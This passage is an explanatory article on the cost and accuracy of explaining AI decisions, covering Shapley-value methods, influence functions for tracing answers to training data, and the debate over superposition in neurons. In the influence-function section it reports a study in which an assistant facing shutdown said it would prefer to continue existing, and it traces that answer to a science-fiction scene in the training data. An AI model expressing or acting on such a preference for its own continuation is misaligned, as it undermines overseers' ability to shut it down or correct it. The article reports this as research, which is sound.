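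Neural networks have no equally reliable shortcut. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing credit back through the network's layers, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as an empirical heuristic for complex architectures.

### Training a second model to explain

An amortised explainer is a second model trained to predict explanations. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains one without computing a true Shapley value. In each training step, a program picks an input and a random set of its variables, runs the original model on that set, and has the explainer assign a credit to every variable. It then adjusts the explainer to narrow the gap between the model's output and the total credit of the variables in the set. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved once for all inputs instead of once for each. After training, each explanation takes a single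 pass through the explainer.

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) extends the method to weighted Shapley values, which can give small sets more influence than large ones or the reverse. FW-Shapley and FastSHAP each explained 1,000 small images in 1.42 seconds on one graphics processor, while integrated gradients, a common alternative, took 147 seconds. Each image had about a thousand variables, too many to compute exact values, so Panda and colleagues could not measure the error directly. Instead, they revealed the pixels of each image in order of estimated importance and checked how accurately the network classified the partial images. FW-Shapley scored 27% higher than FastSHAP on average. This test rewards finding informative pixels but does not measure how far the estimated credits are from the true ones.

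Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built an explainer called Seq2SHAP for their 8-billion-parameter model. It reads the activity at the model's middle layer and needs two runs of the model, one of which produces the answer anyway. An explanation takes 0.13 seconds instead of 23.4. On sets of 64 and 84 test cases, its scores for reliance on text correlated at about 0.99 with those from KernelSHAP at 1,500 evaluations. But each score averages over many words and image regions, so the correlation does not show that the credit given to individual words was right.

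*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a predicting network that needs no separate explainer. The network outputs one credit per variable, and the credits sum to the prediction. Training jointly reduces the prediction error and the KernelSHAP gap. On 25 tabular datasets, the best version predicted about as well as leading methods, and its credits were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's.

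ViaSHAP's credits take no extra computation once the model is in use, but they are guaranteed to be exact Shapley values only if training finds the best possible solution, which it may not. A lender would also have to replace its existing model. Anyone can check that the credits add up to the score, but the network that produces each credit is as opaque as any other network.

### Searching for combinations that matter

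Scoring each word separately can give a misleading explanation. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", such methods give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive without the other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for scoring combinations of words. But a 100-word text has about 79 million combinations of up to five words, too many to score one by one.

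SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations of words have much effect on a language model's output. It masks words using a scheme from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each influential combination then produces a distinctive pattern of changes in the output, which a program can decode to identify the combination. SPEX needs about 20,000 model evaluations for 100 variables and, at the same settings, about 30,000 for 1,000 variables, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of variables.

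*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the evaluations. The paper finds that influential combinations of words tend to be nested. If a group of words ranks among the most influential, then on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one of its words do too. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the language model on each masked input, and fits an ensemble of trees that predicts the output from which words are present. It uses trees because they capture nested patterns well. It then extracts the strongest combinations from the trees, and about 200 terms were usually enough.

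The tests covered film reviews and reading-comprehension paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, encyclopedia questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters. For n variables, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n evaluations, or 768 to 3,072 for 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. If each evaluation took 0.1 seconds, explaining one decision about a 512-word text would take between 15 minutes and an hour on one machine.

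To measure error, Butler and colleagues masked 1,000 new random sets of words and checked how much of the variation in the model's output the explanation predicted. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a regression with one weight per word. SHAP credits had done worse on this test than always guessing the average output, partly because Shapley values divide up one output and are not meant to predict others. A reader could still easily take a word's credit as a prediction of how the output would change without that word. Although the measure is called faithfulness, it compares only outputs and cannot show how the model combined the words.

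ProxySPEX reduced running time by less than it reduced the number of evaluations, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on a small language model and five times as fast on a larger image model.

### A million decisions a day

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an institution makes one million decisions a day and explains each with 2,000 evaluations, or two billion evaluations a day. The table shows the machine time for each day's decisions.

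| Task | At 10 microseconds per evaluation | At 0.1 seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decisions | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| Explaining all of them by sampling | 5.6 hours | 6.3 years |
| Explaining 1% of them by sampling | 3.3 minutes | 23 days |
| Explaining all of them with an amortised explainer | 10 seconds | 28 hours |

With a small credit model, one processor can explain every decision by sampling and still be idle for most of the day. With the slower model, the institution would need more than 2,300 machines to explain all its decisions, but only two to make them. Explaining only the 1% of decisions that people contest would take about 24 machines.

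The last row assumes that the amortised explainer takes about as long as one evaluation. Training the explainer takes additional machine time, once for each version of the model. Running the slower model 2,000 times on each of 10,000 past decisions would take 23 days of machine time, as much as explaining 10,000 new decisions by sampling. The institution makes that many decisions in under 15 minutes, so the explainer would soon save more machine time than its training used.

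If the institution used a tree ensemble, it would need neither sampling nor an amortised explainer. At the speed Mitchell and colleagues measured, eight graphics processors would explain a million decisions by their 100-tree model in less than a second.

### Correlated variables and impossible applicants

A decision can have more than one set of exact Shapley values, and someone has to choose between them however fast they are computed. Suppose a model scores applicants by income alone, but the data also include rent, which is high exactly when income is high. An applicant with a high income scores 40 points above average. If the method replaces a missing income with that of a random person, income gets all 40 points and rent gets none, which shows what the model uses. If it uses the incomes of people who pay the same rent, then rent alone reveals the income and each variable gets 20 points,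 which shows which facts about the applicant go with a high score.

TreeSHAP raises the same problem. Its path-dependent version fills in missing variables from the proportions of training examples on each branch, while its interventional version uses a set of comparison cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two assign different credit to variables whenever the variables are correlated. Marzouk and colleagues described the interventional version as the usual one in SHAP programs, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that the path-dependent version is the most widely used for tree ensembles because it is fast. They also warn that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

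The difference can be large even in a small example. A lender approves only applicants with both a high income and high savings. Half of the people in the training data have a high income. Of these, 80% have high savings, compared with 20% of the people without a high income. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.4, so the credits for an approved applicant must total 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

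| Version of TreeSHAP | Tree that tests income first | Tree that tests savings first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Income 0.45, savings 0.15 | Income 0.15, savings 0.45 |
| Interventional | Income 0.30, savings 0.30 | Income 0.30, savings 0.30 |

The two trees approve the same people, but path-dependent SHAP reverses the order of the inputs' importance from one tree to the other. Interventional SHAP gives both trees the same explanation, but it takes longer because it goes through the comparison cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the standard SHAP package limits these cases to 100.

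Replacing variables independently also creates unrealistic inputs. If a program gives a 19-year-old applicant the credit history of a random person, the result may be a 19-year-old with 30 years of repayments. The training data contains no such case, so the model's output may be arbitrary, yet it still affects how much each variable is credited for the decision. KernelSHAP also usually assumes that variables are independent. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives a medical example in which an explanation method removes a patient's cardiac arrest but leaves the organ failure that caused it.

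Drawing the substitutes from similar people avoids most impossible cases, but it can attribute influence to variables the model never uses, as it did with rent. The complexity proofs also show that exact computation with this method is intractable even for some simple models.

### Unnoticed errors in amortised explanations

An amortised explainer can be accurate on average and badly wrong about an unusual case. Panda and colleagues prove that reducing the training loss reduces a bound on the explainer's average error over all inputs, which does not limit its error on any particular input. If an explainer were seriously wrong about one decision in a thousand, an institution making a million decisions a day would send out 1,000 wrong explanations each day. Many might go to people with rare combinations of circumstances, because the explainer had few similar examples to learn from.

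The error would not be visible in the explanation. FastSHAP and Seq2SHAP shift their credits to add up to the correct total, so even wrong credits pass a check of the total. With sampling, a program can repeat the calculation with different random sets to see how much the credits vary, but repeating a pass through an amortised explainer normally gives the same answer.

An institution could check a random sample of its explanations by recomputing them. With the slower model in the earlier example, recomputing 3,000 explanations, the same number as in the check of a sufficient reason, would take about a week of machine time. This would not confirm any particular explanation outside the sample, so the institution would still need to recompute the explanations for disputed decisions.

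### Longer and more varied cases

Yaacov and colleagues tested how explanations change as the data become more complex. Their models use the sequence of events in a case, such as a hospital stay or a traffic fine, to predict how it will end. They used 22 datasets with up to about 130,000 cases each, up to 1,814 events per case and up to 396 kinds of event. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network and a tree ensemble, and explained ten correct predictions from each model.

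The paper compared its own method, AC4PM, with KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. To avoid impossible cases, AC4PM uses recorded cases and 100 new ones from a simulator trained on the records. It looks for cases with a different predicted outcome, works out which events made the difference, and ranks an event higher if few other events had to change with it.

Running time rose with the complexity of the data for all three methods. For the neural network, AC4PM took 0.03 seconds on a dataset of traffic fines, where cases average 8 events drawn from 10 kinds. It took 571 seconds on a hospital dataset, where cases average 152 events drawn from 251 kinds. Most of this growth comes from comparing recorded cases with each other, not from running the model. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

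Yaacov and colleagues measured an explanation's length by adding events in order of importance until every recorded case that shared them had the same prediction. They found that AC4PM needed a smaller share of a case's events as the number of kinds of event rose, with a correlation of about −0.7, and as cases grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.5. They suggest that predictions in varied processes depend on more specific patterns. LIME and KernelSHAP showed no consistent trend.

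The measure may explain part of the decline. In a varied dataset, few recorded cases share even a handful of events, so a small set of events passes the test more easily. This cannot be the whole reason, because LIME's explanations were put to the same test and did not shrink consistently. The decline is also in the share of events rather than the number. AC4PM's explanations contained 15% of the events in the traffic-fine data, or roughly one event in a case of average length, and 2% in the hospital data, or roughly three.

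## Measured costs of tracing a decision to its training data

To see how much a variable matters to a decision, a program can remove it and run the model again. Removing a training example is harder because the example has already affected the model's parameters. The direct test is to train a new model without the example and compare the two models' outputs. Testing every example in a dataset of 3.8 million this way would take 3.8 million training runs, and each new example would add another. Computing Shapley values for training examples would take even more, since it requires a training run for every possible subset of the data, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, their paper on a software library for attribution.

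### The influence function

Researchers therefore use the finished model to estimate what retraining would produce. Their main tool is the influence function, an idea from statistics. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) credits Koh and Liang with adapting it to deep learning in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. At the minimum, θ*, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. Without z, the remaining slopes no longer balance, and the parameters shift to a new minimum. If the shift is small, it is approximately

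$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) lists the slope of z's loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian H has a row and a column for every parameter and describes how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the parameters move. The inverse of H converts an imbalance in the slopes into the parameter change that restores the balance. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a small imbalance moves the parameters a long way.

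For a decision z′, multiplying this shift by the gradient of the decision's own loss gives the change in that loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it drops out of the ranking:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

If z′ is a language model's answer, its loss is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. A positive score means the answer would have been less probable without z.

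Suppose a model has a single parameter, its guess at the size of a loan in thousands of dollars, and training minimises half the squared error on 100 past loans. The best guess is their average, say 50. One loan was 149, so its gradient is 50 − 149 = −99. The Hessian is 1, and the formula predicts that removing this loan would lower the guess by 0.99. The average of the other 99 loans is 49, so the true drop is 1.

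The Hessian for a credit formula with 15 weights has 225 entries, and a computer can invert it almost instantly even if the lender has millions of past loans. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10^18 entries, which would fill four million terabytes at four bytes each. Older methods avoided writing out the matrix by approaching the answer in steps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reports that this could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. These methods also had to compute the gradient of every candidate training example, usually again for each new question.

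### Approximations that fit in memory

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and simplifies the Hessian within each layer. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs with the error signals passed back to it during training. K-FAC summarises each kind of signal in its own table and treats the two as independent. The largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, have 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. The full Hessian of one such layer would have 2 × 10^15 entries. K-FAC instead inverts the two tables separately, and they have 138 million entries in total. A variant called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature estimate in each direction.

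TRAK, a method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. These random projections roughly preserve how similar two gradients are, and the influence formula depends mostly on that similarity. A program can then compute the short gradients once, store them and reuse them for every new question. A later method, LoGRA, projects a layer's inputs and error signals separately, which keeps the random matrices small too.

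Shortening the gradients loses information. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested LoGRA on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They measured how well LoGRA's scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Cutting the stored gradients from 575 to 36 GiB lowered the correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.31 to 0.14.

Their own method, LoRIF, compresses the projected gradients further. Each layer's projected gradient is a rectangular table, which LoRIF can store as one column and one row whose product approximates the table. A 32-by-86 table then takes 118 numbers to store instead of 2,752. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. The saved space allows longer projections, which usually improve the scores more than the compression harms them.

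### From 52 billion parameters to reusable indexes

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied them to models with at most 300 million. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC and processed dozens of questions together so that they could reuse each training gradient for all of them.

In one test, an assistant about to be shut down answered that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 training sequences that most influenced this answer shared short strings of words with it but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Reversing the order of the key phrases in a training sequence reduced its influence almost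 to zero.

Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed more influential sequences. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between words. They traced the answers only to pretraining, the long first stage on general text, although the assistant had also gone through fine-tuning, a much shorter stage that teaches a model how to respond.

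The largest reusable index so far covers fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues built one for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, from its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples:

| Model and index | Examples | Time to build | Stored gradients | Time to score 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus-70B, smaller index | 3.8 million | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 seconds |
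| Apertus-70B, larger index | 3.8 million | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

Building each index took one or two graphics processors. Scoring an answer against every example then takes less than a second on average.

Pretraining data is much larger. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B, another open model. The Apertus index covers at most 1.9 billion tokens, because Li and colleagues cut off each example at 512 tokens. At the same speed, two processors would need at least 50 years to index 4.6 trillion tokens. The index would fill about 850 terabytes, and scoring 1,000 answers would take six days. Two thousand processors could build it in less than three weeks, so the obstacle is expense. Li and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their method at this scale.

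Larger models slow tracing down less than larger datasets do. In *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the EK-FAC method processed 337 training sequences a second for a model with half a billion parameters and 5.6 a second for one with 110 billion, on the same four processors. The larger model had over 200 times as many parameters but took about 60 times as long per sequence.

### Agreement with retraining

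Researchers have to retrain some models to check whether the scores are right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained three existing models a little further on 512 short passages. They then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 new passages. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the 50 passages matched the ranking found by retraining. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

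| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

MAGIC and AdamW-influence follow the sequence of updates during training. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which uses projected gradients, work from the finished model. Every method that ran on the larger models agreed less with retraining on those models than on GPT-2, but agreement fell little further between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. Training lasted only 16 steps, so this test was easier than tracing an answer through months of pretraining.

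In a harder test, Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on different subsets of the data 400 times and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the results. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.98, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. EK-FAC had scored 0.66 on the same kind of model in the other test, so these correlations mean little without a description of the test.

MAGIC saves intermediate states while training the model, then works backwards through the whole run to calculate how each example affected one answer. It is accurate because it does this calculation instead of using the influence formula's shortcut. It needs roughly one training run per answer instead of one per example, which is still far too many for a large model in daily use. It also requires control of the training, so when the developers of an open model publish only its final parameters, outsiders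 can apply MAGIC to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the shortcut can fail because its formula assumes training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks usually stop before that. The standard repair adds a constant to the curvature, which makes the matrix invertible but changes what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues accepted this change and checked their scores against a calculation that stays close to the trained parameters, rather than against retrained models.

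Retraining is an imperfect standard for measuring the effect of one training example. Two training runs on identical data can give different models, and the random difference may be larger than the example's effect. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining is not the only ground truth for explaining a particular model, because it shows what another model would have done.

Removing one example at a time also misses shared causes. If ten documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model would not know the fact if all ten were removed. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that adding up the documents' scores does not give the group's effect. In an experiment they describe, Coalson and colleagues removed the 10% of documents with the most influence on a small model's toxic output,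 and toxicity fell by no more than 10%. A later version that scored individual words and corrected for several confounding patterns reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

Attribution can still find training data that affects a model's performance. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They traced a broad ability, which is easier than tracing a single answer.

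### What the influential documents contain

When a model says that Paris is the capital of France, a reader might expect the training documents ranked as most influential to say so. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing every sentence they could find that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern, then retraining the model. For cases where the original model had learned the fact or pattern and the retrained one had not, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. Their models were small, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

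The results for grammar varied widely. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the tested pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

For facts, the best figure was 35%. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method used there adjusts for gradient size, which gives very short sentences extra weight.

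The low figures may partly reflect how models learn facts. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the original model answered about 660 correctly. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, the retrained model got 261 of those wrong. It may have answered some of the others using general patterns or sentences the filter missed. So many correct answers may not depend on any small set of documents.

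A model's grammar can also depend on indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) examined 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters. Its main finding was that even among sentences without the pattern, removing the most influential ones reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

### Exact matches in seconds

OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, which requires no gradients. For OLMo-2-32B, it searches all 3.2 billion documents and takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens. It runs on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores, 40 terabytes of solid-state storage and no graphics processors.

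OLMoTrace is fast because a program sorts every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, and a search can find them by repeatedly halving the part left to check. Doubling the corpus adds one step to the search, and 4.6 trillion tokens need about 42 steps. For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text from there to the end. If the corpus doesn't contain all of that text, the entries next to where it would be in the list show the longest opening part that the corpus does contain.

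OLMoTrace then keeps the passages least likely to arise by chance, based on how common their words are. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their words match the question and answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

OLMoTrace finds these matches without using the model that wrote the answer. It would return the same matches if a person had typed the same words, so a match cannot show what caused the model to write them. The model may have learned the fact from paraphrases or other documents that share no long phrase with the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes, supporting evidence or citations. A matching document can contain the right words in a misleading context.

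*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) directly compared training documents that cause a model's output with those that only match its wording. It retrained small models without the documents that different methods had selected. Removing the documents chosen by its own gradient method raised the loss on the test passages more than removing those chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search. The test used only four passages, so the result is weak evidence about text in general.

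Matches may also miss the decision, which is the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision. Some imbalance is inevitable because a short decision contains little text to match.

The display can also mislead because OLMoTrace joins overlapping passages. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that a highlighted passage may therefore never appear as a whole in the data. Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when programmers rename the variables in code excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace finds only short fragments that many files share.

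### Attribution for every answer

An operator that has the full training data can provide exact matches for every answer. Finding them takes 4.46 seconds per answer, so a million answers a day would occupy about 52 machines that each process one answer at a time. With an index like the smaller one for Apertus-70B, three machines could score a million answers a day against the fine-tuning data. That count excludes the work of computing each answer's gradient, which takes about three times as much arithmetic as a single pass over its text. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) calls even one such calculation per user question prohibitive and proposes doing the work at an earlier stage.

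A trained model can also approximate influence rankings, as it can Shapley values. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to do this, and it processes examples 18 times as fast as the fastest comparable method. Like an amortised explainer, the small model can be wrong about an unusual case without any sign of the error. Some developers build retrieval of training data into the language model itself, as in Steerling-8B.

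Influence scores for pretraining data remain practical only for selected answers, small models or samples of the corpus. Retraining is practical for testing a few suspected groups of documents, but if the model is large, researchers usually retrain a smaller one in its place.

Even an accurate ranking would leave much of a decision unexplained. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many sequences, so the top ten documents may account for only a small part of the total. The ranking also does not show what the model learned from each document. Matlin and colleagues note that shared words, text structure or a text's source can all produce the same score, so any pattern in the list is a hypothesis to test.

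A refused applicant would not learn what to change from a list of influential past borrowers, and the list would expose other people's records. But it could help an engineer who suspects that wrongly recorded defaults affected the refusal. If the credit model is small, the engineer can then correct those records, retrain the model within minutes and see whether the decision changes.

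## Experiments on whether larger models are harder to interpret

SHAP credits link a decision to its variables, and influence scores link it to training data, but neither shows what the model computed in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation by working out what a network's parts do. Many of them expected this to become harder as models grew, and since October 2026 they have debated whether that expectation was based on a mistake.

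### Neurons and circuits

A large language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes every token separately. The units of the MLP are its neurons. In many current models, neuron i takes the list of numbers x that represents a token so far and computes its activation:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

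Here g_i and u_i are lists of learned weights. SiLU stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate that opens or closes the neuron. The second factor sets the activation's strength and sign. The neuron then adds a_i times a fixed list of numbers, w_i, to x, and later layers take the result as input. A neuron can therefore push x only along w_i or in the exact opposite direction, with a strength that depends on the context. Researchers call the two signs of its activation its poles.

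A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable task. In an image model, for example, neurons that respond to windows and wheels can feed a neuron that responds to cars. Circuits are easiest to interpret when each neuron stands for one recognisable thing. Early studies of image networks found many such neurons, but they also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known one responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

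Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small one-layer language model. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rating scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

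### Superposition

The leading explanation for these results was superposition, the supposed overlapping of internal features. Two neurons, for example, can store three features:

| Internal feature | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for cats, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in the cats row and adds the results. A picture of a cat gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other features, and the network can discard the negative numbers. This works perfectly when only one feature is present. If the picture shows a cat and a car, each gives only 0.5, and if it shows all three things, the activations cancel and every result is 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons could use it to store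 far more features than neurons with little interference.

In this network, the negative pole of neuron 1 responds to cars and violins. Looking for what cars and violins have in common would be a waste of time, because the network could just as well have paired cars with cats. If real networks work like this, descriptions of single neurons reveal little about how the model works.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract many interpretable features from their one-layer model. But the autoencoder only approximates the original network, so its errors can make an explanation less faithful. It also has to grow if the original model stores more features.

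This is why superposition seemed likely to make larger models harder to interpret. A larger model represents more rare facts, names and phrases, so there are more features to untangle. But it also has more neurons, so overlap gets worse only if the number of features grows faster than the room for them.

### Size comparisons in image and language models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the effect of scale with human volunteers in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Volunteers saw some images that strongly activated a unit and some that did not, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understands the unit should choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models.

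Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the newer models had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and some of the most recent models did worse. The nine models differed in design and training as well as size, so the study could not isolate the effect of size. The results are evidence against the hope that interpretability improves automatically as models get better, but they do not show that it declines steadily with size.

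In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024), Heyen and colleagues used LIME to explain individual decisions by four sizes of DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text. They compared the words that LIME marked as important with the words that people had marked. The larger models classified more accurately, but their explanations did not agree better with people's. Heyen and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations may reflect the model's internal process less closely as size increases. But agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so LIME may also have been right, and the larger models may have relied on words that people would not have chosen. All four models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

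A study from May 2026 compared three types of circuit in language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Attention-layer design affected the results more than model size did. Researchers who compare different model families can therefore mistake an effect of design for an effect of scale.

### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, published his essay on 15 October 2026. He argues that he and much of the field misread the original evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study most neurons directly. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

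Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the neurons look even less coherent than they were. He applied changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

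Cammarata trained versions of this improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. This tests the effect of size better than comparing nine unrelated models, because the versions share a basic design. It also distinguishes between two theories about what a network does when it has too few neurons. Under superposition, a small network should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Under the other theory, its neurons should cover broader categories, and this is what Cammarata found. For example, the small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds.

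However, "easily interpretable" is his own judgement and can't be compared with the volunteers' scores in the 2023 study. An image classifier that sorts pictures into about a thousand categories also needs to store much less than a language model, which must handle names, facts and idioms in many languages.

Cammarata also re-examined the two most famous examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The other example is a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to use. That would require some later neuron to read that combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that none does. He knows of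 no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata proposes an explanation for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic, which he calls recursive generalisation. He watched neurons during training and saw them develop new functions from their original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, researchers can explain a combination that looks arbitrary in the finished neuron by tracing how it developed. A combination produced by superposition would have no particular reason behind it.

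For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of its neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the other 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

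### How thresholds change the percentages

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. In Cammarata's example, a neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who counts the weaker activations as well as the strong ones finds several related jobs for the neuron instead of one.

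A cut-off can be a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation or a percentile of all its activations, and the choice makes a large difference for rare subjects. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one token in 100,000. If an auditor examines the top 0.1% of tokens, only one in 100 will be a strong example, and the neuron may seem to respond to almost anything. With a cut-off at half the maximum activation, the same neuron would seem to respond to a single subject. Cammarata opposes a single standard for all neurons and prefers to base the cut-off on each neuron's own range.

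Auditors also have to decide what counts as one job. They could count a neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages as having one job or two. The tools make mistakes too. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it used only earlier text.

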